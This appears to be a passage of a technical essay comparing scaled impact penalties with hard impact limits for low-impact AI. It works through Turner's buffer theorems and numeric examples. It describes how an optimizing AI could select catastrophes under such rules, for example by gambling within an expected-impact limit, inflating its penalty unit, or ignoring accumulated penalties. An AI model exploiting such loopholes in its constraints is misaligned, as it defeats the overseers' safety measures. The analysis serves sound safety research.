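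On the graph, the string runs straight from the null plan to the catastrophe. At an impact of 4, its height is 0.4, so the good plan, at 0.3, is below it. Naiff and Goel worry that a designer who gradually weakens the penalty may not find a range that is both safe and effective, because the transition from a useless AI to a harmful one may not be smooth. In this example, the scaled penalty has no such range, but the hard limit does.

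Brooks and Geoffrion note that each point on the string corresponds to a *mixed strategy*, which picks between options at random. If the AI could confine everyone with a probability of 40% and otherwise do nothing, its expected utility would be 0.4 and its expected impact would be 4. By these numbers the gamble beats the good plan, which is why the good plan is below the string. Brooks and Geoffrion add that mixed strategies need a legitimate and acceptable interpretation, and a 40% chance of a catastrophe isn't an acceptable substitute for redesigning some junctions.

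Adding more plans doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a continuous range of options, adapted from a blog post about training neural networks. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If sin x is the impact and 1 − cos x is the utility, the options form a smooth curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that gets steeper throughout. A hard limit of 0.6 selects the option with impact 0.6 and utility 0.2, and a limit of 0.8 selects the one with impact 0.8 and utility 0.4. A scaled penalty selects zero impact if R is below 1 and the maximum impact if R is above 1. At exactly R = 1 the two extremes tie. The penalty selects none of the infinitely many options in between, whatever the value of R.

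This is a known weakness of weighted sums, which combine several objectives into one by giving each a fixed weight, as a scaled penalty does with utility and impact. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) describes weighted sums as a standard technique for generating the Pareto front. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that weighted sums find only the two ends of a front with the unfavourable shape, and warns against relying on them without knowing the shape beforehand. This literature usually minimises every objective, which turns the graph upside down, so the shape called concave here is called convex there.

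*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), on designing structures that are stiff but use little material, points out that a weighted sum can still find solutions in the unfavourable part of a front if the search stops at a local optimum. No small change would improve such a solution, although a better one may exist elsewhere. An AI that searched this way might settle on redesigning the junctions because it never considered a lockdown. But a designer who relies on this needs the AI to overlook plans, which becomes less likely as the AI gets better at searching.

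### Which shape favours which rule?

The two examples differ in the good plan's utility as a fraction of the catastrophe's. The table keeps the impacts from the road-safety example, 4 for the good plan and 10 for the catastrophe, and varies only the good plan's utility. A hard limit always selects the catastrophe once R reaches 2.5 times the value that first allows the good plan.

| Utility of the good plan | Good plan from (scaled penalty) | Catastrophe from (scaled penalty) | Ratio |
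|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | R = 10 | none |
| 0.5 | R = 8 | R = 12 | 1.5 |
| 0.625 | R = 6.4 | R = 16 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | R = 5 | R = 30 | 6 |

At 0.5, the AI chooses the good plan under the scaled penalty, but the designer has less room for error than under the hard limit. The two rules leave equal room for error at 0.625, and above that the scaled penalty leaves more.

For any good plan and catastrophe, with doing nothing at (0, 0), let k be the catastrophe's impact divided by the good plan's. The hard limit's ratio is k. Theorem 4 gives the scaled penalty's ratio as

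(k − 1) × u_good / (u_cat − u_good).

As in the previous section, the AI chooses the good plan at some R only if that plan offers more utility per unit of impact than the catastrophe, so u_good/u_cat must be greater than 1/k. The scaled penalty leaves more room for error than the hard limit if the expression is greater than k, that is, if u_good/u_cat is greater than k/(2k − 1). When the catastrophe has ten times the good plan's impact, the two thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.53. As k grows, the second threshold falls toward one half. So if the good plan has less than half the catastrophe's utility, the hard limit leaves more room for error, however large the catastrophe's impact is.

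The scaled penalty therefore suits tasks where utility rises steeply at first and then levels off, such as spam filtering, because a modest plan achieves most of the possible utility. The hard limit suits tasks where modest plans make little progress and only drastic ones come close to the maximum, such as preventing road deaths or eradicating a disease. With more than three plans, a task can show both patterns, since the string may bend at some good plans and pass above others.

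A designer can sometimes change the shape by making utility level off, as described in the previous section. If x is the share of road deaths prevented and utility is x/(x + 0.1), the good plan scores 0.75 and the catastrophe scores about 0.91. Under a scaled penalty the AI then chooses the good plan from R ≈ 5.3 to R ≈ 37.7. But the designer has to realise that the shape needs changing, and accept that preventing the first 30% of deaths will count for almost five times as much as preventing the remaining 70%. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for an unfavourable shape near a given limit requires knowing the trade-off curve there, and finding that curve means solving the problem with the hard limit anyway.

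### Turner's theoretical reasons for scaling

In his reply to Hobson, Turner said there were "good theoretical reasons" not to use constraints, beyond the computational ones, but he didn't list them. He also granted that the condition for a safety margin is "nice and simple" under a hard limit. The post gives two reasons for focusing on the scaled penalty, and one of its propositions shows a smaller advantage.

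One reason is that a scaled penalty "tends to place catastrophes farther along" as R increases. When utility lies between 0 and 1, the built-in limit from the previous section guarantees that no catastrophe is selected at a lower R than under a hard limit. In the factory example, the catastrophe is selected at R = 20 instead of 3. But good plans are also selected later, and some are never selected. In the road-safety example, both rules select the catastrophe at R = 10, but the scaled penalty never selects the good plan. Turner's "tends to" is therefore fair, but the tendency depends on the good plan achieving most of the goal.

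He also says that scaling captures diminishing returns. It does in the sense that the AI first takes the options with the most utility per unit of impact, and needs a larger R to take those with less. A hard limit restricts impact regardless of how much utility each unit yields. However, Theorem 8 describes the plans the AI selects and doesn't guarantee that the available plans have diminishing returns. In the road-safety example, returns increase. The good plan offers 0.075 utility per unit of impact, and going from there to the catastrophe offers about 0.117 per additional unit. Under a scaled penalty, the AI skips the good plan, so the returns on the plans it selects still never increase as R grows.

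The smaller advantage, from Proposition 2, is that a scaled penalty doesn't need a rule for breaking ties. Suppose two plans have a utility of 1, one with an impact of 2 and the other with an impact of 5. Under a hard limit of 6, the AI takes the first only because of the separate tie-breaking instruction mentioned earlier. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general version: the best solution under a hard limit is only guaranteed to be *weakly efficient*, so another solution may match it on one objective and beat it on the other. Under a scaled penalty, the AI automatically takes the plan with less impact when two plans have equal utility. Plans with different utilities can tie only at a single value of R, and any increase in R breaks the tie.

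Turner kept using scaled penalties. In the next post of the same series, he changes what the penalty measures but still multiplies it by λ, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he also describes subtracting a penalty. He doesn't argue against constraints in either. His later criticism of his own work concerns a different assumption, that reward functions specify an AI's goals, which he calls a misconception in a note on another post about the method. If he is right, an AI trained on u − I/R may not maximise it, and building a hard limit into the reward wouldn't guarantee that the AI respects the limit.

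## How much impact can be allowed before a catastrophe is selected?

A designer could start with an allowance so small that the AI does nothing, then raise it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe, because after a million steps without any effect, the next one could jump past the whole safe range. They also doubt that a safe range always exists.

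### Steps that skip the safe range

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans similarly argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a designer who lowers the scaling factor λ in fixed steps may always jump from a value at which the AI does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

In the factory example, an AI under a scaled penalty improves the machinery when R is between 1.25 and 20, which means that λ is between 0.05 and 0.8. Suppose the designer starts at λ = 10 and subtracts 1 each time. At λ = 1 the AI still does nothing. The next step, λ = 0, removes the penalty altogether, and the AI seizes the other factories. If she halves λ each time instead, she reaches 0.625 after four halvings, and the AI improves the machinery.

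Halving λ doubles R. The top of the safe range is 16 times the bottom, so doubling R can't jump over the range, though it could if the top were only 1.5 times the bottom. Whether a step can jump over the range depends on the ratio of the range's top to its bottom compared with the factor by which the designer's step raises R, not on the number of idle steps beforehand.

Sometimes no range of limits lets the AI act while keeping its impact small. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if people can tell that the AI has done anything at all, they may report and comment on it, and this might affect the development of AI, economic policy or even philosophy. An AI that can predict these effects may have only two options, doing nothing or having a large impact.

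Lindner and his co-authors describe another case, in which an AI runs a chemical plant. Its reward depends on the rate of production, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste. Some reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, while others produce toxic waste. With a large λ the plant doesn't run, and with a smaller one the AI may pick a reaction that releases little waste, most of it toxic. No value of λ helps because the penalty measures the mass of the waste instead of its toxicity, and a hard limit on mass would fail for the same reason.

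### The buffer

TurnTrout replaces the hope that the safe range is wide with a condition that a designer can try to prove. Let R_sat be a value of R by which the AI has certainly selected a satisfactory plan, and let R_cat be a value below which it certainly hasn't selected a catastrophe. The plans have a buffer of α, where α is greater than 0, if

R_cat ≥ (1 + α) × R_sat.

With a buffer of 1, for example, R_cat is at least twice R_sat.

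A designer who knows the buffer can multiply R by up to 1 + α at each step until the AI selects a satisfactory plan. Before that happens, R is below R_sat, so the next value is below (1 + α) × R_sat, and therefore below R_cat. She can't reach a catastrophe without first trying a value at which the AI does the job, but she still has to recognise that the job is done and stop raising R.

A larger buffer also saves time. If R has to grow by a factor of a trillion before the AI does anything useful, a designer who can multiply it by 4.5 at each step needs 19 steps, compared with 40 for one who can only double it.

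### Proving a buffer from four numbers

A designer could calculate the buffer exactly by working out which plan the AI selects at every R, but the list of plans is usually far too long. TurnTrout's Theorem 11 guarantees a buffer from four numbers instead:

- c, the least impact of any catastrophe
- r, the greatest impact of any satisfactory plan on the frontier
- u_bottom, the lowest utility in the satisfactory range
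- u_top, the highest utility in that range

The restriction to the frontier leaves out wasteful plans, which the AI wouldn't choose anyway. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and c is greater than r. The proof also needs a satisfactory plan, called the top plan, that reaches u_top with an impact of at most r.

The proof begins with the value of R by which the AI must do the job well enough. At any R, the top plan scores at least u_top − r/R. A plan with a utility below u_bottom scores less than u_bottom, even if it has no impact. The AI therefore rejects all such plans once u_top − r/R ≥ u_bottom, which gives

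R_sat = r/(u_top − u_bottom).

Next comes the earliest point at which a catastrophe could win. The built-in limit already rules out any plan with an impact above R, so R_cat = c. Dividing R_cat by R_sat gives the simple criterion:

(c/r) × (u_top − u_bottom) ≥ 1 + α.

The refined criterion uses the fact that a catastrophe has to beat the satisfactory plans as well as the null plan. A satisfactory plan on the frontier scores at least u_bottom − r/R, and a catastrophe scores at most 1 − c/R. For the catastrophe to match the satisfactory plan, R must be at least (c − r)/(1 − u_bottom). With this as R_cat, the criterion becomes

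(c/r − 1) × (u_top − u_bottom)/(1 − u_bottom) ≥ 1 + α.

The refined criterion is easier to satisfy than the simple one only if u_bottom is greater than r/c, though TurnTrout writes that it is always easier. If catastrophes have ten times the impact of satisfactory plans and u_bottom is 0.05, the simple criterion puts the earliest catastrophe at 10r and the refined one at about 9.5r. Both are valid, so the designer can use whichever is larger.

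### What the designer has to know

The number c has to cover every catastrophe the AI could choose, including those nobody has thought of. The designer doesn't need to know the utility of these catastrophes, because the proof holds even if their utility is 1. But she should count every seriously harmful plan as a catastrophe when she estimates c, because the theorem doesn't prevent the AI from choosing a seriously harmful plan that falls just short of her definition.

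On the frontier, more utility always comes with more impact, so r is the impact of the best plan in the satisfactory range. To estimate r, the designer needs some idea of how a capable AI would do the job.

The designer partly chooses u_bottom. Lowering it widens the satisfactory range without raising r, but the AI may then select a worse plan. With an impact ratio of 10 and a u_top of 0.7, a designer who accepts a utility of 0.1 can guarantee that R_cat is 6 times R_sat. If she requires a utility of 0.6, the guarantee falls to 2.25 times.

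The value of u_top isn't a free choice, because some plan has to reach it. TurnTrout's formal statement assumes only that at least one plan lies in the satisfactory range, which isn't enough. Suppose the designer accepts utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, and the AI has these plans:

| Plan | Impact | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Null plan | 0 | 0 |
| Weak plan | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Good plan | 1 | 0.4 |
| Catastrophe | 10 | 1 |

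The good plan is in the range and has a tenth of the catastrophe's impact. According to the simple criterion, the AI should select a satisfactory plan by R ≈ 3.3. Instead, it switches from the weak plan to the catastrophe at R ≈ 16.2. It never selects the good plan, which doesn't beat the weak plan until R exceeds 90. TurnTrout's informal version of the criterion avoids this mistake by using the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans, since the best one then exists by definition. In this example the difference is zero, so the criterion guarantees nothing.

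Hobson's rescaled example is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The ordinary plan's utility is 10⁻⁹⁹⁹, so u_top − u_bottom is at most 10⁻⁹⁹⁹. Multiplying that difference by the impact ratio, 10⁵⁰, gives at most 10⁻⁹⁴⁹, but the criterion requires a product greater than 1. The utility has to level off because even an enormous impact ratio can't make up for such a narrow satisfactory range.

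### A worked case

TurnTrout's example has catastrophes with at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and satisfactory utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. Setting r to 1 and c to 10 gives:

| | R_sat | R_cat | R_cat ÷ R_sat | Buffer α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple criterion | 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Refined criterion | 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 | 9/0.6 = 15 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

TurnTrout correctly gives a buffer of 2 for the simple criterion but calls the refined result "4.5-buffering". By the post's definition, 4.5 is 1 + α, so the buffer is 3.5.

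The post also sets two exercises. The first asks what impact ratio guarantees a buffer of 2.6 under the refined criterion when satisfactory utilities run from 0.5 to 0.7. (ratio − 1) × 0.2/0.5 must be at least 3.6, so the ratio must be at least 10, which is TurnTrout's answer. The second asks for the buffer when the impact ratio is 7 and the satisfactory range is 0.5 wide. TurnTrout divides 7 by 0.5, which makes 1 + α equal to 14 and the buffer 13. The criterion multiplies them, so 1 + α is 3.5 and the correct buffer is 2.5. A designer who relied on TurnTrout's answer would think she could safely multiply R by 14 at each step, when the criterion only supports 3.5.

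If the designer knows r as well as the ratio, she may not need to search. TurnTrout suggests using R_sat to choose a reasonable R on the first try. In the worked case, any R from about 3.3 to just under 15 is safe. If she picks 7, which is about twice the lower limit and half the upper limit, the choice is still safe if r and c are both double or both half what she thought.

### The hard limit's guarantee

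A hard limit needs less information. Once R reaches r, the AI can choose the top plan, so it chooses something with at least that much utility. It can't choose a catastrophe until R reaches c, so the ratio R_cat/R_sat is c/r. In the worked case, the ratio is 10, which gives a buffer of 9, compared with 3.5 for the scaled penalty.

The hard limit's guarantee is always larger than the one from Theorem 11. The refined criterion multiplies c/r − 1, which is less than c/r, by (u_top − u_bottom)/(1 − u_bottom), which is at most 1. The simple criterion multiplies c/r by the width of the satisfactory range, which is less than 1 unless the designer accepts every utility from 0 to 1.

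However, Theorem 11 doesn't get everything it could out of the four numbers. To find R_sat, the proof relies on the top plan. To find R_cat, it compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan that might have a utility of only u_bottom. But the top plan is available there too, and a catastrophe has to beat it. This gives

R_cat = (c − r)/(1 − u_top).

In the worked case R_cat is now 30 instead of 15. The ratio is 9 and the buffer is 8, almost as good as under the hard limit. For other satisfactory ranges it can be much better. The table gives the guaranteed R_cat/R_sat when the impact ratio is 10:

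| Satisfactory utilities | Simple criterion | Refined criterion | Comparison with the top plan | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 5 | 7.5 | 45 | 10 |

In the last row, a catastrophe provides at most 0.1 more utility than the top plan, so R must be very large before the AI will accept nine more units of impact. In the first row, a scaled penalty provides almost no guarantee.

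Turner later summarised his theorems by writing that the measure only has to penalise catastrophes about ten times as heavily as the most impactful reasonable plan. That is enough for a hard limit but not for a scaled penalty, because under a scaled penalty the AI skips a good plan that offers less utility per unit of impact than the catastrophe.

These guarantees are lower bounds, so the actual margin may be much wider. In the factory example, the impact ratio is 3 and the good plan has a utility of 0.8. If the designer accepts utilities from 0.5 to 0.8, the refined criterion guarantees a ratio of only 1.2, but the actual ratio under the scaled penalty is 16. The guarantee is lower because the criterion has to allow for a catastrophe with a utility of 1 and a nearly adequate plan with no impact, neither of which exists in the factory example. The hard limit guarantees a ratio of 3, and the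 actual ratio is also 3. A designer who can prove only the four numbers gets a stronger guarantee from the hard limit in most rows of the table, even though the scaled penalty might allow a wider margin.

### Where to start

A buffer doesn't tell the designer where to begin. TurnTrout gives the example of a team that has proved a buffer of 1 and plans to start at R = 1, raising it modestly until the results are good. Suppose the AI first selects a satisfactory plan at R = 0.001 and first selects a catastrophe at R = 0.002. The proof is correct, but the AI already selects the catastrophe at the team's starting value of R = 1.

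TurnTrout's solution starts R at the impact of making one paperclip and raises it by the same amount each time. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the built-in limit ensures that the AI's first plans have no more impact than making a paperclip. The steps are also safe if the buffer is at least 1 and no satisfactory plan is selected before the starting point. The first step doubles R, and later steps raise it by smaller proportions, such as 10% when going from ten paperclips to eleven. But a task that needs an allowance of a billion paperclips takes about a billion steps, unless the designer can prove that a buffer exists and multiply R instead.

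Turner had already set the allowance at N times this unit in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, where the AI estimates the unit again at every time step. An AI could weaken the whole penalty by inflating this estimate, so Turner penalizes any action that the AI expects to raise the unit by 1.01, which is more than any utility can offset. He also suggests estimating the impact of 50 similar small actions and using the smallest result above zero, or the smallest ever calculated. The unit doesn't have to match a paperclip's impact exactly, because a unit that is too small only makes the AI more cautious than necessary.

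In 2018, Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it slowly. He admitted that nobody knows which new plans N + 1 allows before trying it, and advised designers to stop as soon as the system is usefully intelligent. He also agreed with a critic that the scheme invites abuse, since greedy people would be tempted to keep raising N. He saw no reliable way to find the lowest useful and safe level automatically without bringing in human values. Theorem 11 partly solves the problem of N + 1, since a designer with a proven buffer knows which increases are safe. But she must still decide which plans are satisfactory and which are catastrophic.

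Later versions of the penalty no longer use the paperclip as the scale. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) uses the agent's own abilities instead. Naiff and Goel give the formula as the total change in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, divided by its total ability to achieve them if it does nothing. Suppose the agent could expect rewards of 10, 20 and 10 on three other goals after doing nothing, and 12, 16 and 10 after some action. The changes are 2, 4 and 0, which add up to 6, and the total after doing nothing is 40, so the penalty is 0.15 before multiplication by λ.

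This removes the units from the penalty, but a 1% change in ability means much more for a powerful agent than for a weak one. Turner later pointed out that this scale weakens the penalty as the agent gains power. He proposed dividing instead by how much the agent would lose if it did nothing for one step rather than acting optimally. Neither scale gives the designer a starting point as easy to interpret as the impact of one paperclip.

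### How could anyone know the impact ratio?

TurnTrout doesn't offer a method for measuring c/r and concedes that reasoning about the ratio will still be informal, but considers it "informal reasoning about the right thing", which is better than assuming that the penalty is probably severe enough. This is an improvement because a designer can at least argue about whether wiping out a city has ten times the impact of running a factory well, whereas it is hard to argue about whether λ should be 0.3 or 0.03.

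Testing could supply part of the answer. Lindner and his co-authors expect designers to try out the baseline, the measure and the strength of the penalty in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. Their example is a trading AI, which designers can run on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Such tests could give a reasonable estimate of r, because designers can watch the AI do the job and measure the impact. Designers would learn much less about c, which depends on the least impactful catastrophe among all the plans the AI could choose. A test environment may not contain the options that would be catastrophic outside it.

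The designer may also misread the results. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI may foresee long-term effects that people don't, so the designer could believe she is still in the safe range after leaving it. They relate this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In 2023 they concluded that using even a correct measure of impact as a satisfactory constraint was still an open problem.

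Estimates may also go out of date as the AI becomes more capable. In 2018 Turner imagined an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware, and expected it to have roughly the same impact budget as before but to make several times as many paperclips, because it would use the budget more efficiently. In Theorem 11's terms, r falls for any given utility, which widens the buffer. But a more efficient AI might also find catastrophes that require less impact, which lowers c. A ratio of 10 for one version of a system is therefore weak evidence about the ratio for the next version, and a designer who upgrades the AI should estimate r and c again before reusing the old R.

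### Exempting the intended effect

Armstrong and Levinstein respond to the dial problem by keeping the general penalty strict and exempting the effect the designers want. They reason that designers can't list the bad effects in advance but often have a clear idea of the good one. The simplest version exempts the content of the AI's messages. The AI can then give useful advice without a penalty for the advice itself, while the penalty still blocks other routes to influence. The messages can still be dangerous because nothing limits their content.

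A more elaborate version uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse, since saving the Earth is a very large impact. So one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each acts as if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss and little would happen, so each AI can give its coordinate at almost no penalty. Together the two coordinates deflect the asteroid, although neither AI has a larger allowance. The method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it can see is false.

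## Does either rule hold when outcomes are uncertain and actions repeat?

So far, each plan has had one known utility and one known impact, and the AI has chosen only once. A real AI can't be sure what its plans will lead to, and it acts repeatedly. When outcomes are uncertain, most kinds of hard limit fail to block some catastrophic plans, including the one in Hobson's objection. Repeated actions are a problem for both rules unless the AI keeps track of the impact it has already had.

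### Three ways to limit an uncertain impact

When a plan has several possible outcomes, "impact at most R" can mean different things:

- An *expected limit* requires the average impact, weighted by probability, to be at most R.
- A *probability limit* allows a chance of at most δ that the impact exceeds R.
- An *every-outcome limit* requires the impact to be at most R in every outcome that could happen.

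Researchers study these limits in constrained Markov decision processes, which model an agent that acts step by step and must keep some cost within bounds. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives the standard definition, which limits the expected total cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead gives each cost a limit and a permitted probability of exceeding it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study a limit that must hold with probability one, and note that most work on safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost.

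*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) treats expected, almost-sure and "anytime" limits in one framework. An anytime limit must hold at every moment. Because impact is never negative here, the running total never falls, so an anytime limit is the same as an every-outcome limit.

### Gambling within an expected limit

In the road-safety example, a hard limit of 4 made the AI redesign some junctions. A limit of 4 on expected impact also permits the earlier gamble, a 40% chance of confining everyone to their homes. The AI prefers this gamble because its expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for redesigning the junctions.

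Lowering R doesn't make the AI choose the good plan again. For any R below the lockdown's impact of 10, the best gamble is a lockdown with probability R/10, so even a limit of 1 leads to a 10% chance of catastrophe. A scaled penalty at least makes the AI do nothing in this range.

The factory example looked safer because improving the machinery (impact 1, utility 0.8) achieved nearly as much as seizing the other factories (impact 3, utility 0.9). A hard limit of 2 made the AI improve the machinery. If the limit of 2 applies to expected impact instead, the AI does better by tossing a coin between the two plans, which gives an expected utility of 0.85. Any limit on expected impact above 1 leads to some chance of the catastrophe, so the designer can no longer safely set the limit anywhere between 1 and 3, as she could when impacts were certain.

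A hard limit of 1 on expected impact also allows the AI to gamble on Hobson's plan, which the limit was meant to exclude. The plan has an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of carrying it out has an expected impact of 1 and an expected utility of 10⁹⁵⁰. The AI prefers this gamble to the ordinary plan, which has a utility of 10. Hobson's objection to scaled penalties therefore applies to limits on expected impact too, although the chance of disaster is far smaller.

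Forbidding the AI to toss coins wouldn't be enough. It could let its choice depend on something unpredictable, such as the last digit of a temperature reading, or find a plan that is risky in itself.

Castellano and colleagues show how much damage can vary under a limit on expected damage. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With the limit set at 5 units, the policy they analyse goes left with a probability of 5/6 each time. Damage averages 5 units, but about a third of episodes exceed that, and about 2.6% cause at least 20 units. An agent that went left exactly five times and then right would earn the same average reward with no variation. The limit permits both policies and gives the agent no reason to prefer the steady one.

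### Limiting the probability of a large impact

A probability limit caps the chance of disaster, but it doesn't account for how far the impact exceeds R. If δ is 1%, Hobson's plan can go ahead with a probability of 1%, compared with 10⁻⁵⁰ under the expected limit. The gamble's expected utility is then 10⁹⁹⁸, so the AI would take it even if it achieved nothing the other 99% of the time.

Bounded utility helps when outcomes are uncertain. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a chance δ of catastrophe can add at most δ to a plan's expected utility. An ordinary plan with a utility of 0.5 therefore beats a gamble that does nothing 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time, because the gamble has an expected utility of at most 0.01.

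The AI can still add the risk to the ordinary plan. In the road-safety example, with R = 4 and δ = 1%, its best option is to redesign the junctions with 99% probability and confine everyone with 1% probability. This raises expected utility from 0.3 to 0.307. The gain is tiny, but under a hard limit there is no penalty for permitted risk, so the AI takes the full 1%.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measuring impact as the largest change in any outcome's probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of a particular catastrophe that would otherwise never happen has an impact of about 0.01. A hard limit of 0.01 would permit that chance, much as a probability limit with δ = 1% does.

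### Counting every possible outcome

An every-outcome limit excludes all of these gambles, whatever the catastrophe's utility. Under it, the AI redesigns the junctions at R = 4, and it can't give Hobson's plan any chance of going ahead unless R is at least 10⁵⁰.

Almost anything an AI does could have a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. If changing who wins an election has an impact above R, an every-outcome limit forbids the AI from making breakfast. If applied strictly, this limit may leave the AI with only the null plan.

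They argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high-impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They ask instead which changes someone could have predicted beforehand. Apricots were about as likely to help Bob as Alice, so the breakfast hardly changes either candidate's chances, whereas a plan with a 1% chance of taking over the world makes a takeover more likely. A measure based on probabilities can distinguish these cases, but an every-outcome limit that compares each result with what would have happened otherwise can't.

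A designer might tell the AI to ignore extremely unlikely outcomes. If the AI ignores outcomes above R whenever their combined probability is at most δ, the rule is again a probability limit.

Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest damage budget with which an agent can safely take an action. The calculation uses the worst result that has any chance of happening, so a one-in-a-million result counts as much as a likely one. This makes the budget easier to learn in one respect, because the agent only has to find out which results are possible, not how likely they are.

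To apply a limit to every outcome, an AI that learns from trials must first observe the rare outcomes. The number of trials needed for each action in each situation is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the probability of the rarest outcome. By the paper's formula, if μ is 1%, a small problem with ten situations and two actions needs about 900 trials of each action in each situation to find all the outcomes with 95% confidence. If μ is one in a million, it needs about 9 million. No feasible amount of testing would reveal a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of catastrophe. In practice, an every-outcome limit covers only the outcomes that the AI's model of the world includes.

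### What a scaled penalty guarantees under uncertainty

A scaled penalty compares plans by expected utility minus expected impact divided by R. The table gives the probability of catastrophe that the AI chooses under each rule, if it can randomise as it likes:

| Rule | Road safety, R = 4 | Hobson's plan, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected limit | 40% | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Probability limit, δ = 1% | 1% | 1% |
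| Every-outcome limit | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 100% |

The scaled penalty never gives the AI a reason to choose randomly between two plans, because the gamble's score is a weighted average of their scores and can't be higher than both. In the factory example at R = 4, the good plan scores 0.55 and the catastrophe scores 0.15. Adding a 1% chance of the catastrophe to the good plan lowers its score by 0.004, so the AI doesn't add it. If R is too small for the AI to choose a catastrophe outright, it is also too small for the AI to add any chance of it to a better plan.

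However, the AI may accept a risk that comes with a useful plan. Suppose the factory could adopt a new process with a 90% chance of working (impact 0.5, utility 1) and a 10% chance of causing an explosion (impact 6, utility 0). The expected utility is 0.9 and the expected impact is 1.05. At R = 2, the process scores 0.375 and improving the machinery scores 0.3, so the AI chooses the process. A limit of 2 on the impact of every possible outcome would rule out the process because the explosion has an impact of 6.

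Bounded utility limits such risks. When utility is between 0 and 1, the built-in limit applies on average, so any plan that beats doing nothing has an expected impact of at most R. If impact is never negative, *Markov's inequality* then implies that the chance of an impact of c or more is at most R/c. If the chance were any higher, those outcomes alone would push the expected impact above R. At R = 2, for example, the chance of an impact of 6 or more is at most a third.

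An expected limit gives the same guarantee without requiring bounded utility. In the road-safety example, the AI reaches the maximum exactly, since 4/10 is 40%.

The guarantee is weak unless a catastrophe has far more impact than the good plan. The good plan beats doing nothing only when R is larger than the plan's impact, because its utility is at most 1. If a catastrophe has ten times that impact, any R large enough for the AI to choose the good plan puts R/c, the bound on the chance of catastrophe, above 10%. To prove this way that the chance is below one in a million, a catastrophe must have more than a million times the good plan's impact. TurnTrout's ratio of 10 gave a comfortable buffer when each plan had a known impact, but it guarantees much less when outcomes are uncertain.

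The guarantee is stronger when a satisfactory plan achieves nearly the maximum utility of 1. If that plan has utility u_s and impact I_s, the AI's chosen plan has an expected impact of at most I_s + R(1 − u_s). Suppose a spam filter has an impact of 1 and a utility of 0.999, a catastrophe has an impact of 1,000, and R = 10. Comparing the chosen plan with doing nothing shows that its chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, while comparing it with the filter lowers that bound to about 0.1%. Both bounds depend on the AI's own estimates, so the real chance can be higher if the AI underestimates a danger.

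Without a bound on utility, uncertainty makes the scaled penalty even less safe than it seemed in Hobson's example. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a St. Petersburg coin, which someone flips until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip produces 2 happy lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The payoff doubles each time the probability halves, so each possible outcome adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite.

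Suppose the coin produces paperclips instead, and the measured impact is 1 if heads comes on the first flip, 2 on the second, 3 on the third, and so on. The expected impact is only 2. If utility is unbounded and equal to the number of paperclips, the AI would create the coin under a scaled penalty at any R, however small, whereas for a finite list of plans with finite utilities, some R was always low enough to prevent a catastrophe. A limit of 2 on expected impact also allows the coin. If utility levels off as x/(x + 10), where x is the number of paperclips, the coin's expected utility is only about 0.3, and an ordinary plan that makes ten paperclips with an impact of 1 beats it.

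### An AI that forgets its past penalties

An AI that keeps making new plans can accumulate penalties without limit, even if each plan's total penalty was acceptable when the AI made it. In Turner's 2018 example, an AI expects a press of a button to bring 0.5 utility at a penalty of 0.1. It would never plan to press the button more than five times, because the penalties would outweigh the gain. But suppose it presses once and gains nothing. If it ignores the penalty it has already received, the next press offers the same expected utility and penalty, so it presses again. If the presses keep failing, it continues until it learns that the button doesn't work. After 20 presses, the penalties add up to 2, twice the highest possible utility.

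Turner solved this by carrying past penalties forward. The AI subtracts them from the score of any plan that involves further action, but not from the score of doing nothing from then on. After three failed presses, a fourth scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the AI presses again. A fifth press would score 0, the same as stopping, and a sixth would score −0.1, so the AI stops after four or five presses.

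The exception for doing nothing is essential. If the AI subtracted past penalties from doing nothing too, they would cancel out when it compared its options, and it would press as often as before.

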